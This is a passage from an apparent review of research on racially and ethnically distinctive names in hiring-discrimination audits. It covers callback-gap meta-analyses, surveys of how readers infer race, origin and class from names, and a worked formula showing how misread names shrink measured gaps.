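The evidence makes a pure class explanation unlikely, but it is weaker than it looks, partly because each comparison involved only eight or nine names. More seriously, a mother's schooling describes the families who chose a name, while the objection is about the families employers imagined. The Maurice and Jerome result had already shown that the race people associate with a name can differ from the race of most people who have it.

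### The gap across many experiments

By 2020 researchers had repeated the exercise many times. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, gathered 306 correspondence experiments from studies that first appeared in English between 2005 and 2020, with more than 900,000 fictitious applications between them. They covered ten grounds of discrimination, and 143 of the experiments concerned race or national origin. For each experiment they calculated a ratio:

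discrimination ratio = (share of minority applications with a positive reply) ÷ (share of majority applications with a positive reply)

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, 6.45 percent of applications with Black names received callbacks, compared with 9.65 percent of those with white names. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 0.67, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe this gap as 50 percent more callbacks for white names, which is equivalent to a third fewer for Black names.

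Across the 143 experiments the average ratio was 0.66, so minority applicants got 34 percent fewer positive replies, with a margin of error from 30 to 37 percent. This nearly matches the Boston and Chicago result, which the analysis did not include because it dates from 2004. The average stayed similar when the researchers removed extreme results and when they corrected for the tendency of small studies to be published only if they find an effect.

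The average combines groups with very different results. Applicants with Arab, North African or Middle Eastern backgrounds did worst, with 46 percent fewer positive replies. *Understanding ethnic hiring discrimination* (Lippens, Dalle and colleagues, 2023) gives 41 percent, from the later published version of the analysis. In the 2021 paper, the shortfall was 43 percent for East and Southeast Asian applicants, 36 percent for Black applicants and 30 percent for South Asian applicants. For Hispanic applicants it was 13 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers dropped one outlying experiment, it rose to 18 percent and became distinguishable from zero.

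Results also varied between experiments by much more than sampling error could explain, so a new audit in another country or industry could easily find a gap much larger or smaller than one third. Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, answered online advertisements with more than 9,000 résumés from fictitious recent graduates, and the Black applicants received about 14 percent fewer interview requests. In Europe, ethnic discrimination in hiring fell over the period covered by the meta-analysis.

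Researchers have also used the method outside hiring, writing to landlords, politicians, public officials and doctors' offices. When Gaddis and Raj Ghoshal wrote to people looking for a roommate, the results for Asian and Hispanic applicants depended on whether the first name was typically white. There are at least two explanations. Some readers may have assumed that an applicant with a typically white first name was white, and others may have recognized the applicant's ethnicity but expected someone more like themselves. Both would produce the same replies, so counting replies can't distinguish them.

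### What a reply does not explain

Economists usually distinguish two reasons for discrimination. In *taste-based* discrimination, employers avoid members of a group because they dislike dealing with them or worry that their staff or customers do. In *statistical* discrimination, employers use group membership to guess at things a résumé doesn't show, such as motivation or skill, and their guesses may be wrong.

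Bertrand and Mullainathan thought that neither theory fitted their results well. The gap widened as résumés improved, but under both theories it should have narrowed. If employers were guessing at hidden skill, solid credentials should have helped Black applicants more than white ones, because there was more doubt to remove. If employers simply disliked Black applicants, they would have lost more by turning down a strong one than a weak one. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that busy employers may stop reading when they reach a Black name and so never see the credentials. This would also explain why the gap was so similar across occupations.

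Later audits have tried to explain discrimination by studying where it occurs. Lippens, Dalle and colleagues sent 1,780 applications from Flemish and non-Flemish candidates and matched the replies to data on each employer and occupation. Non-Flemish candidates got fewer positive replies, but the gap was smaller at large organizations and at non-profits. The theory of statistical discrimination predicts the smaller gap at large organizations, because a personnel department with standard procedures learns more about each candidate and has less need to guess. But Lippens and colleagues concede that recruiters at these organizations may just be following the rules, whatever they believe.

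Van Borm, Lippens and Baert argue in *An Arab, an Asian, and a Black Guy Walk into a Job Interview* (2022) that audits can give only indirect evidence of why employers respond differently to different names. Researchers see whether an employer replied but cannot ask why without revealing the experiment. They instead asked 473 Americans with hiring experience to rate invented candidates, which measures opinions but not real hiring decisions.

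### How researchers chose the names

Most researchers have put little effort into choosing names that employers will recognize. In September 2016 Gaddis searched for every correspondence audit since 1970 that had used names to signal race, and found 89, 72 of which had appeared since 2010. Ten percent gave no details of how they chose the names. The most common approach, at 37.5 percent, was to reuse Bertrand and Mullainathan's list or one from the popular book *Freakonomics*. Another 17.5 percent took names from published lists of popular names, which often contain no information on race, and 17.5 percent used birth records without testing the names on anybody. Only the remaining 17.5 percent asked people beforehand how they read the names, and often they asked very few people or only college students.

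Reusing a list makes studies easier to compare, but it applies old choices to new settings. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from babies born in the late 1970s, who were in their twenties when the résumés went out. A Lakisha finishing college in 2014 would be unusually young for her name, and employers may wonder about her in ways that the Chicago survey could not have detected. Researchers gave surnames even less attention. According to Gaddis, earlier audits often paired some Black first names with a predominantly Black surname and others with a predominantly white one within the same study, and nobody had tested what difference that made.

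Gaddis thought three audits showed what might be at stake. All three tested whether employers value credentials from for-profit colleges as much as those from other colleges, and also varied the applicants' race. They covered many of the same cities at around the same time, yet by his account they reached quite different conclusions about racial discrimination.

In *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants*, Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2016) used surnames to signal race and first names only to signal gender, because they wanted names that conveyed race without strongly suggesting class. According to *Race and gender may not affect employer interest in resumes* (2016), a University of Missouri release about the study, the Black applicants were called Washington or Jefferson, the Hispanic ones Hernandez or Garcia, and the white ones Anderson or Thompson. The researchers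 sent nearly 9,000 résumés to employers in seven cities and found little evidence that employers preferred any group.

The design removes much of the objection about class, but it may also remove much of the racial signal. The release cites census figures to justify the surnames, but employers may not know that 75 percent of Jeffersons are Black, or that the share of Washingtons is even higher. When Gaddis later showed people white first names with Black surnames, 68 percent still thought of a white person. If employers read Darolia's names the same way, fewer than a third of them realized that the applicant was supposed to be Black, and a true gap of three percentage points would have shrunk to about one. With some 3,000 applications for each group, chance could produce differences of around a point and a half, so an audit like this could easily miss discrimination as severe as that in Boston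 and Chicago.

Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, signalled race with both first names and surnames. They also found no consistent sign of lower callback rates for minority applicants, which complicates that explanation.

| Audit | Résumés | How the names signalled race | Callbacks by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001–02 | 4,870, in two cities | Distinctive first names with surnames to match | A third fewer for Black names |
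| Darolia and colleagues, 2013–14 | Nearly 9,000, in seven cities | Surnames only | Little evidence of a gap |
| Deming and colleagues, 2014 | 10,492, in five metropolitan areas | First names and surnames common in each group | No consistent gap |

Deming and colleagues designed their experiment to compare colleges, which made it less sensitive to race. They sent four résumés to each vacancy, all for applicants of the same race and sex, and varied only the education and work history. Their racial comparison is therefore between applicants to different jobs, whose callback rates differed a lot. Rates ranged from 5.8 percent in Miami to 11.5 percent in Los Angeles, and were more than twice as high in customer service and sales as in accounting and finance. The comparison between colleges, made within each vacancy, was precise enough to detect a gap of two percentage points between business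 degrees from large online for-profit colleges and those from nonselective public ones.

They also chose names that were common in each group, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for the most distinctive ones, so the racial signal may have been weaker here too. Race may still have affected how employers valued education. J-PAL, a research center that summarizes randomized experiments, notes that for jobs with no educational requirement, nonwhite applicants with a degree were no more likely to get a callback than nonwhite high school graduates.

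The audits differed in other ways. Darolia and colleagues tested only certificates and associate degrees, from colleges with a local campus, and included administrative and information technology jobs. Deming and colleagues added bachelor's degrees and online colleges but covered only business and health jobs. Both studies came twelve years after Bertrand and Mullainathan's work, although Nunley and colleagues' 14 percent gap among recent graduates suggests that discrimination had not disappeared. With so many differences, three or four audits can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the names. A single audit that randomly gave some Black applicants distinctive first names and others only a Black surname would be a much better test.

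The meta-analysis by Lippens and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because they could not get the data they needed to include Darolia's audit and did not sort the experiments by how clearly the names signalled race.

Most audits assume, without testing it, that employers perceive the race a name is meant to signal. This assumption matters less when an audit finds a gap. The names were assigned at random, so employers must have responded to something in them, and if some missed the racial signal, the gap among those who noticed it was probably larger. When an audit finds no gap, employers may have missed the signal, so researchers need to ask people what they infer from the same names before concluding that employers treated the groups alike.

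## Surveys of the race and ethnicity people read into names

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested each of their names on 30 people. Gaddis tested each of his on nearly 800 and randomly varied the surname paired with each first name. The larger sample makes his rates accurate to within about five percentage points for most combinations, and the random pairing shows how the first name and the surname each affect people's perceptions.

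### The questionnaire

Between September 2014 and August 2015, Gaddis recruited people with American addresses through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 8,424 who started the survey, 7,881 finished. He posted it in weekly batches, prevented anyone from taking it twice, and read the workers' message boards to check that nobody was giving away its purpose.

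He tested 200 first names: 80 that mostly Black mothers had chosen in the New York birth records, 80 that mostly white mothers had chosen, and 40 Hispanic names. He counted Jasmine and Kiara as Black, although more white than Black mothers had chosen them, because researchers had used or might use them to signal Black applicants.

Each person saw eight Black names, eight white names and four Hispanic names. A random 30 percent saw only first names, and the rest also saw surnames. The Black surnames ranged from Washington to Mosley, and 52.8 percent of people named Mosley were Black in the 2000 census. The white surnames, such as Becker and Walsh, were all more than 95 percent white. Hispanic surnames such as Orozco and Hernandez were about 94 or 95 percent Hispanic.

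People could type "none" but did so in only 4.8 percent of answers. The question may have encouraged them to find an association, since it asked directly about race and listed white, Black, Hispanic, Latino and Asian as examples. Some of them might not have thought about race without that prompt, which an employer skimming applications doesn't get.

### What a surname adds

The table gives the share of respondents who read the race that Gaddis meant the first name to signal.

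| First name | No surname | Surname of the same group | Surname of another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75.0% | 82.5% | 66.5% (white surname) |
| White | 87.3% | 92.4% | 67.9% (Black surname), 17.8% (Hispanic surname) |

A Black surname raised the rate for Black first names by 7.5 points, and a white surname lowered it by 8.5. A Hispanic surname had a much larger effect. Fewer than one in five respondents thought a person with a white first name and a Hispanic surname was white, compared with two-thirds when the surname was Black.

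The census figures may explain this. Almost everyone named Hernandez is Hispanic, but 42 percent of Jacksons are white, so a reader who sees Emily Jackson has good reason to rely on the first name. Most people have never seen those figures, but they may have learned similar patterns from the people they have met.

Respondents read white names as intended more often than Black names when the names appeared alone or with a matching surname. Across all versions of the survey, the rate for white names was slightly lower, at 73.4 percent compared with 74.7 percent for Black names, because many white names appeared with mismatched Hispanic surnames.

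### Differences between first names

When paired with a Black surname, DaShawn, Tanisha, Tremayne, Jamal and DaQuan were each read as Black by more than 95 percent of respondents, but Bria, Sade, Kaylah, Lyric and Jasmine by fewer than 65 percent. Of the 80 Black names, 30 were read as Black by more than 90 percent of respondents and 20 by fewer than 75 percent, a rate Gaddis considers too low for an experiment. Respondents read the white names more uniformly. With a white surname, 67 of the 80 were read as white by more than 90 percent, and only Maxwell (74.3 percent) and Cheyanne (55.6 percent) fell below 75 percent.

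Only 80 percent of the Jamals in New York had Black mothers, but this does not show that people exaggerate how Black the name is, because the respondents had also seen a Black surname. By the arithmetic used for surname geocoding, the surname Jackson multiplies the odds that a person is Black rather than white by about 7. The odds for Jamal alone are 4 to 1, so the odds for Jamal Jackson are about 29 to 1, or a 97 percent chance of being Black. The respondents were therefore about right, assuming that every Jamal without a Black mother is white and that Black Jacksons choose the same first names as other Black families.

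Respondents were further off with Jasmine. The same calculation gives at least a 78 percent chance that a Jasmine Jackson is Black, but fewer than 65 percent of respondents thought of a Black woman when they saw Jasmine with a Black surname. People seem to know that Jamal is a Black name without tracking what share of Jasmines are Black.

Respondents were more likely to read a Black name as Black when the mothers who chose it had less education. Gaddis divided the Black names into a top quarter, middle half and bottom quarter by the share of mothers with at least some college. Averaged over all surname versions, respondents read 91.8 percent of names from the quarter with the least educated mothers as Black, 76.8 percent from the middle half and 59.5 percent from the quarter with the most educated mothers.

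To separate education from race, Gaddis chose pairs of names such as DaQuan and Jabari, which were equally likely to belong to Black children in the birth records but differed in the mothers' education. Respondents identified names that more educated mothers tended to choose, such as Nia, Malcolm and Malia, as Black much less often than DaShawn or Lakisha.

He also estimated the effects together, using odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Respondents had 2.84 times the odds of reading a name as Black if it came from the least educated quarter rather than the middle. They had 3.73 times the odds if only Black mothers chose the name rather than no Black mothers. On this scale, moving from the middle to the least educated quarter had as much effect as adding 79 percentage points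 to the share of Black mothers. Nearly all the names on the list had a Black majority, so this does not mean that class matters more than race for names in general.

For white names the pattern ran the other way and was weaker. Respondents read 64.0 percent of names from the least educated quarter as white, compared with 75.7 percent from the most educated quarter. Perhaps people expect Black names to come from poorer families and white names from richer ones. They may also have heard names like DaShawn more often as examples of a typical Black name. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

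Gaddis's respondents recognized Black men's names (77.3 percent) a little more often than Black women's (71.9 percent). Johfre tested 228 American names and found that people were much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. People's guesses about age poorly matched the average birth year of a name's real bearers, so a researcher who picks names from the right decade of birth records may still send employers a misleading signal.

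### Differences between respondents

Black respondents read 79.6 percent of Black names as Black, compared with 75.1 percent for White respondents and 67.7 percent for Asian respondents, the lowest rate. After Gaddis adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the odds that Black respondents would recognize a Black name were 1.43 times those for White respondents. This ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is, since it would correspond to a rate of about 81 percent, against 75.1 percent for White respondents.

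White respondents recognized white names most often, at 74.7 percent, compared with 67.7 percent for Black respondents. Respondents between 25 and 49 recognized Black names slightly more often than those under 25 or over 50. Accuracy was about the same for men and women and across education levels.

These gaps between groups are much smaller than the 32-point gap between Black names given by the least and most educated mothers. Researchers worried about names being misread will therefore gain more from choosing better names than from knowing exactly who will read the applications. The makeup of the panel matters little for the same reason. Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more educated than Americans overall, and Black people are slightly underrepresented among them. But if the share of Black respondents had been five points higher, the average rate for Black names would have risen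 by only about a quarter of a point.

### How misreading shrinks a measured gap

With a few assumptions, we can work out how much of a gap an audit misses when employers misread the names.

Suppose employers call back a share *W* of the applicants they believe are white and a share *B* of those they believe are Black, so the true gap is *W* − *B*. Let p_B be the share of employers who read the audit's Black names as Black, and p_W the share who read its white names as white. Suppose also that everyone who misses the signal perceives the other race. The audit then records

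callbacks for Black names = p_B × *B* + (1 − p_B) × *W*

callbacks for white names = p_W × *W* + (1 − p_W) × *B*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

measured gap = true gap × (p_B + p_W − 1).

If every employer reads every name as intended, the factor is 1 and the audit measures the whole gap. If employers are equally likely to read white and Black names as Black, the factor is 0 and the audit finds no gap, however much they discriminate.

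Gaddis's rates give the factors below, with the measured gap that each would produce if the true gap were five percentage points.

| Names for the Black applicants | Names for the white applicants | p_B | p_W | Factor | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black first name and surname | White first name and surname | 0.825 | 0.924 | 0.749 | 3.7 points |
| Black first name only | White first name only | 0.750 | 0.873 | 0.623 | 3.1 points |
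| Black first name, white surname | White first name and surname | 0.665 | 0.924 | 0.589 | 2.9 points |
| White first name, Black surname | White first name and surname | at most 0.321 | 0.924 | at most 0.245 | at most 1.2 points |

The last row resembles Darolia's audit, which signalled race with surnames. That row's p_B is an upper limit because it counts everyone who did not answer "white", including people who answered "none" or named a different group.

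The Boston and Chicago audit found callback rates of 9.65 percent for applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names, a third lower. If the first row held for this audit, employers would have called back 10.0 percent of the applicants they took for white and 5.7 percent of those they took for Black, 43 percent lower. This correction is probably too large, because Bertrand and Mullainathan tested their names beforehand and drew the Black ones from less educated families, whose names people most readily recognize as Black.

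The choice of Black first names can change the result just as much. With white names at 92.4 percent, Black names from the least educated quarter give a factor of about 0.84 and those from the most educated quarter about 0.52. An audit using names like DaQuan could therefore report a gap more than 50 percent larger than an audit of the same employers using names like Nia.

Smaller gaps also take more applications to detect. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the factor by which the gap shrinks, so a factor of 0.749 requires 1.8 times as many as perfect reading of the names would, and a factor of 0.52 requires 3.7 times as many. A researcher who plans an audit around the expected true gap will send too few applications.

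The formula depends on assumptions that could push the answer either way.

This calculation assumes that everyone reads a name as either white or Black, but some people have no racial association with a name. If that is true of everyone who misses the signal, and if employers treat applicants whose names they don't associate with a race halfway between white and Black ones, the factor becomes (p_B + p_W) ÷ 2. For matched surnames that is 0.87, so the audit would understate the gap by an eighth instead of a quarter. The true understatement for matched names is probably between these two figures.

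The formula also assumes that employers who miss the signal would have discriminated as much as those who notice it. If the most prejudiced employers are also the best at recognizing Black names, an audit understates the gap by less than the formula implies. It understates the gap by more if the employers who recognize Black names best discriminate least, which could happen if many of them are Black.

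Employers may not interpret names as Mechanical Turk workers do, and hurried employers may not read them at all. Finally, the formula assumes excludability, meaning that names affect employers' responses only through the race they signal. But Crabtree et al. found that racially distinctive names also signal social class, which could widen or narrow the measured gap for reasons unrelated to misreading.

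### Full names and Hispanic surnames

In a companion article on Hispanic first names, Gaddis found that respondents recognized 90 percent of the names as Hispanic when the surname was also Hispanic, according to *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names* (Martiniello and Verhaeghe, 2022). As with Black names, the rate fell as the mothers' education rose.

In *Selecting Names for Experiments on Ethnic Discrimination*, Baert, Lippens and Van Borm (2022) asked 190 Americans on Prolific, another paid-survey site, to sort full names into White, Black, Hispanic, Arab, Asian or German American, or "none of the above". They tested 192 combinations of first name and surname, 16 for each sex in each group. About 25 people rated each name, so the share who put a single name in a given group is accurate only to within 10 to 20 percentage points. Averages over many names are more reliable.

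Half of the first names in each minority group sounded English and half sounded typical of the group. All the surnames were common within the group. The table gives the share of raters who identified the intended group, averaged over the 16 names in each cell.

| First name | Black American names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|
| English-sounding | 36% | 87% |
| Typical of the group | 67% | 92% |

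The white names averaged 92 percent, almost exactly what Gaddis had found with matching surnames on a different site seven years earlier.

A Hispanic surname was nearly enough by itself for raters to identify a name as Hispanic. They did so 91.7 percent of the time for Laura Ramirez and every time for Miguel Fernandez. A Black surname had little effect unless the first name also suggested that the person was Black. Only 37.5 percent of raters thought Michelle Jefferson was Black, although three-quarters of Americans with that surname are. The figure was 30.8 percent for Samuel Banks, 12.5 percent for Charles Williams and zero for Madison Bolden. Jermaine Jackson was the most recognizable Black name on the list, at 88.9 percent.

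These figures support the suspicion that Darolia's audit missed discrimination because employers did not notice the surnames. They also suggest that this problem affects Black applicants much more than Hispanic ones, so it does not explain well why the audit found no clear gap for Hispanic applicants.

Baert and colleagues recommend 56 of their names to other researchers, but some of the recommendations are weak. They wanted names that signalled both the intended group and a working- or middle-class background, so they scored each name against others of the same sex, group and type of first name, and picked those with the highest totals. A name could therefore qualify because the names it was compared with scored poorly. Marcus McCray is on the list although only 46.2 percent of raters thought the name belonged to a Black person. By the formula above, an audit that relied on such names would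 measure less than two-fifths of the true gap. Anyone who uses the list should first check what share of raters placed each name in the intended group.

American researchers ran three larger surveys in 2021, with 4,026 respondents and 600 full names. People chose from a fixed list of racial groups with no "don't know" option. The most recognizable names were Thomas Wagner for white people (93.1 percent), Wei Li for Asian people (91 percent), Lakisha Jackson for Black people (89.1 percent), and Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez for Hispanic people (87.5 percent each).

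No name reached the 95 percent that Gaddis found for DaShawn and Jamal. Careless answers are a likely reason. Some participants rushed through the questions, and anyone who picks at random from six options will usually be wrong, which would lower the rate for every name, even the easiest to identify. In these surveys people identified names from their own racial group 85 percent of the time and names from other groups 71 percent of the time, a larger difference than Gaddis found between Black and white respondents.

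Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected race ratings for a larger set of 1,000 first names and for 21 surnames. For 336 of the first names, they gathered ratings of 26 other characteristics. These ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and sex. To show that the choice of names affects results, they repeated Christopher DeSante's *Working Twice as Hard to Get Half as Far*, an experiment on race and attitudes to the poor.

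Gaddis chose names that researchers might use as signals, so his averages describe how well distinctive names work. To estimate how often a recruiter would recognize a typical Black applicant as Black from the name, a researcher also needs ratings for ordinary names like Anthony and Ashley, which a list of 1,000 names can include.

### Surveys in Belgium and eight other European countries

European audits usually measure how employers treat people from a particular country, such as Morocco or Turkey. Martiniello and Verhaeghe tested whether people can infer a particular country from a name. In April 2021 they surveyed 990 adults of Belgian parentage in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Each rated ten names from a pool of 180.

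Respondents first classified a name as Belgian, from elsewhere in Europe, from outside Europe or a combination of these, or said they did not know. If they chose a foreign origin, they then typed the country. The table gives the rates for full names in which the first name and surname came from the same country.

| Origin of the name | Did not answer "Belgian" | Placed it correctly inside or outside Europe | Named the country |
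|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 98.9% | 48.2% | 34.0% |
| Turkish | 98.7% | 42.6% | 34.5% |
| Congolese | 98.6% | 42.1% | 11.4% |
| Polish | 98.5% | 61.8% | 35.0% |

The researchers conclude that Belgians distinguish Belgian names from foreign ones but seldom recognize a particular origin. The last column gives the best evidence for this, because the researchers' scoring distorts the other two columns.

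In the first column, "don't know" counts as a correct answer for a foreign name, so 98.9 percent means only that almost nobody took a Moroccan name for a purely Belgian one. The middle column is too strict. A respondent who described Mohamed Abdelaziz as "Belgian and non-European" was marked wrong, although that accurately describes a Belgian with Moroccan parents. Some respondents also put Turkey in Europe, which the researchers counted as a mistake. The country question avoids most of these problems, and two-thirds of people still could not name the right country, whether Morocco, Turkey or Poland.

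When a Belgian first name was paired with a foreign surname, the share of respondents who named the right country fell from 34.0 to 21.3 percent for Moroccan names and from 34.5 to 24.5 percent for Turkish ones.

An audit in Belgium can therefore use names to compare Belgian applicants with foreign ones, but it can't easily show whether employers treat Turks and Moroccans differently. If most employers see both only as foreign, the two groups will get similar replies, even from an employer who would favor one of them if they could tell them apart. Recruiters may recognize origins somewhat better than the people in this survey, since older and more educated respondents did better and, as Martiniello and Verhaeghe point out, recruiters tend to be older and more educated.

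Ghekiere, Martiniello and colleagues (2025), in *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin*, extended the work to nine countries, with 8,240 respondents and 1,078 names. In Belgium, 55 percent of respondents correctly identified the region of origin of Congolese names, compared with 38 percent for Senegalese names and 20 percent for Nigerian ones. Congo was a Belgian colony, and Ghekiere and colleagues suggest that Belgians know these names because more people of Congolese origin live among them. Among the names the researchers had chosen as Congolese, the rate was 78 percent for Sarah Bokungu and 13 percent for Serge Tandia.

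Familiarity with local minorities would also explain why Germans recognized Turkish names best among those from Muslim-majority countries. This explanation fits Britain poorly, because far more people there have Nigerian than Senegalese roots, but respondents recognized the Senegalese names best among the African ones. Perhaps this is because many Nigerian first names sound English to British readers, but the researchers did not test this.

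Comparisons between the nine countries are also limited because the researchers drew up most of each country's list separately, from names common there. When Germans and Spaniards score differently on Turkish names, the difference could come from the readers or the names. Isolating the effect of the country would require showing the same names in several countries. *Beware of names*, a survey of 900 people in Italy, Germany and the United States that focused on class and gender, likewise used about 120 first names and 120 surnames in each country.

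### How far context changes a reading

Gautam and colleagues call perceptions of names "highly contextual", and the surveys show which parts of the context matter. The effect of the surname is the best established, because Gaddis assigned surnames at random. His data also show clear differences between groups of respondents, although he could not assign people to those groups at random.

The way researchers ask the question matters too. Ghekiere and colleagues asked Belgians for a region and recorded a success for more than half of the Congolese names. Martiniello and Verhaeghe asked for a country and recorded a success for about one in nine. Much of the difference must come from the question, but the two surveys also used different names and different samples. Nobody in these studies randomly assigned people to an open question or a fixed list for the same names, which would measure the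 effect of the format directly.

There is little evidence on whether people in different parts of the United States read names differently. Crabtree and Chykina showed that the chance that someone with the surname Jackson is Black depends on the county, but they used population records and did not survey people's assumptions. Gaddis found no substantive differences between how respondents in New York and those elsewhere read names. The test was rough, because both New York and the rest of the country contain large Black neighborhoods and nearly all-white towns. Comparing mostly Black areas with mostly white ones would be more informative, and Gaddis's data might allow this because he asked respondents for their zip codes.

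When nearly everyone he surveyed agreed on a name, these influences could have had little effect on the answers overall. If 95 percent of respondents read DaShawn as Black, at least 90 percent of any half of the sample did too. But a group that made up only a tenth of the sample could have split evenly. The average is therefore a safe guide to how most American adults read DaShawn, but a much weaker one for a small group such as recent immigrants. It also doesn't cover people in other countries, and the European surveys tested names from local minorities, not Black American ones.

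## Experiments on the class, education and traits that names suggest

Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for class effects by comparing, within each race, names chosen by mothers with more and less schooling. Other researchers have since asked people directly what class, education and character a name suggests, and a few have also tested whether those impressions change what people do.

### How class can enter a racial gap

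Suppose every employer reads an audit's names as the researcher intended. The gap in callbacks can still mix two things:

observed gap = effect of perceived race + (difference in perceived class × effect of perceived class)

As an invented example, say 60 percent of employers assume that applicants with the Black names come from working-class families, and 20 percent assume this of applicants with the white names. An applicant taken for working class loses 4 points from the callback rate, whatever their race, and an applicant taken for Black loses 2 points. The audit then records a gap of

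2 + (0.40 × 4) = 3.6 points.

A researcher who reports 3.6 points as the effect of race with class held equal has overstated it by 80 percent.

The class term is a product, so it is zero if either part is zero. Political scientists call the first case *information equivalence*, meaning that the name changes what readers believe about race but not their other beliefs. Excludability is a weaker condition, because it allows a name to change readers' beliefs about an applicant's class as long as those beliefs don't affect how they respond. A survey can therefore show that names violate information equivalence, but showing that they violate excludability requires evidence about responses.

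### Education, income and class

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 people in the United States gave 151,899 evaluations of 1,000 full names. For three of the surveys, all from 2021, the researchers combined the ten most common distinctive first names of each of four groups with the ten most common distinctive surnames. They asked respondents how much education a person with each name had probably completed and whether the person's income was probably low, middle or upper.

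Respondents expected people with Asian names to have slightly more education than people with white names, followed by people with Black names and then those with Hispanic names. Expected income followed the same order, except that it was about the same for white and Asian names. For education, the order is more informative than the levels, because respondents could not choose anything below high school or between high school and a bachelor's degree.

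The respondents had guessed each person's race and citizenship before answering these questions, which may have brought stereotypes to mind. In a fourth survey, 5,631 people answered only about social class, in their own words, and the order was similar. White names averaged between middle and upper class, Black names between middle and working class, and Hispanic names slightly lower still. People put a few Black names above the middle class and a few white names below it, but most white names ranked above most Black names.

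The fifth survey came closer to the situation of an employer, who can see an applicant's education on a résumé. Each of its 1,858 respondents read one sentence saying that a named person had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state school, or a bachelor's degree from a private Ivy League school, and then chose the person's class. Respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names when both had a high school degree or both had a state school degree. The gap was considerably smaller, but still present, when both had an Ivy League degree.

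That result makes sense if people think of class partly as family background. A degree shows how much schooling someone has had, but not what work their parents did. An audit that gives all applicants the same credentials may therefore equalize their education without equalizing their perceived class. But a full résumé also has an address and a work history, and respondents who had seen those might have relied less on the name.

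Gaddis (2023), in *Signaling Class*, collected class perceptions of 636 full names from 7,695 people. The class of the families who use a name, as shown in birth records, strongly affected the class people perceived in Black names but had only a small effect for white names. People also disagree about individual names. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI systems, a human panel read Black-coded names as lower status 56 percent of the time.

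Some names also suggest that their bearer is an immigrant. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, took the twelve men's names they had used in an audit and showed each one to about 65 people. The table averages the answers over the four names in each group.

| Names | Working class | Working or lower middle class | Immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|
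| White, such as Ethan Miller | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Black, such as Jamal Gaines | 29% | 49% | 14% |
| Hispanic, such as Joe Garcia | 29% | 47% | 41% |

Respondents would have taken the Hispanic names for immigrants' names more often if the researchers had not avoided Spanish first names. Their audit e-mails asked legislators about voting, and they did not want the senders to seem ineligible to vote. When they replaced Joe with Jose before Garcia and Martinez, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to think he was an immigrant and 19 points more likely to think he was not a citizen.

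### Do officials act on perceived class?

In *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, Butler and Homola (2017) defended using names to signal race. They reexamined an audit from the summer of 2010, in which Butler had sent 6,951 e-mails to state legislators under 123 names. White legislators had answered e-mails sent under white names more often than those sent under Black or Latino names.

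Butler and Homola used a commercial voter database to find almost 9.3 million people who shared a first name with one of the 123 aliases. From these records, they worked out how well off and educated the people with each name were, how likely they were to vote, and which party they belonged to. If white legislators were ignoring Black constituents because they expected them to be poor or not to vote, they should also have ignored constituents within each race whose names suggested they were poorer.

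They found no sign of this. None of the 15 correlations they calculated within racial groups was statistically significant. The average size was 0.1, so such a characteristic explained about 1 percent of the variation in reply rates, compared with 11 percent for race. The racial gap also stayed the same when they adjusted for the characteristics of each name's bearers.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it measures the circumstances of people who have a name, while legislators could act only on what they imagined. Crabtree and colleagues object to such data for this reason, since Americans know little about how income differs between groups. Second, each name went out on only 51 to 66 e-mails, so chance alone would typically move its reply rate by 6 or 7 points. With 35 to 46 names in each group, a correlation had to reach about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance.

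Landgrave and Weller measured class by how survey respondents perceived names. In October 2018 they wrote to 4,460 state legislators under their twelve names, asking for help registering to vote. Names that more respondents thought suggested low status had received fewer replies, both within and between racial groups. Their estimate implies that legislators would answer Jamal Gaines about 10 percentage points less often than Ethan Miller because of perceived class.

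The share of people who took a name for working class was 14 points higher for the Black names than for the white ones, and a name that everyone thought low status would have lowered the reply rate by about 30 points. In the model above, multiplying the two gives a class term of about 4 points. The shortfall for Black names was about 3 points, so class could account for all of it. Once Landgrave and Weller allowed for perceived class, Black names no longer did worse, but Hispanic names still did.

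The margin of error on that class term runs from about zero to 8 points. This range is probably too narrow, because twelve names are very few for separating the effects of class, race and immigrant status, and one unusual name could change the result.

Both studies can be right about names, since Butler and Homola claimed that legislators did not respond to class, not that names say nothing about it. That would make the second part of the product zero, however large the first part was. The response to class may well differ between settings, since a landlord has an obvious reason to care whether a tenant is poor, while an official answering a factual question has less reason to care. But this can't fully reconcile the two studies, because both concern state legislators answering e-mails from constituents.

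Landgrave and Weller measured class better, but Butler and Homola used ten times as many names. Surveying people about all 123 names and rerunning the 2010 analysis with their answers would be a much stronger test than either study, and it would not require another audit.

### Character and productivity

Employers care about more than class. In *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, Abel and Burger (2023) asked people what a worker's name suggested about the worker's character and ability, and then had them choose whom to hire.

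One experiment used the first names of 30 real workers, with their consent, who had transcribed financial receipts in an earlier study. Ten names were distinctly Black, ten distinctly white and ten ambiguous. Each of 1,500 Americans recruited to act as employers rated six of the names. More than half of these recruits had been involved in hiring at work.

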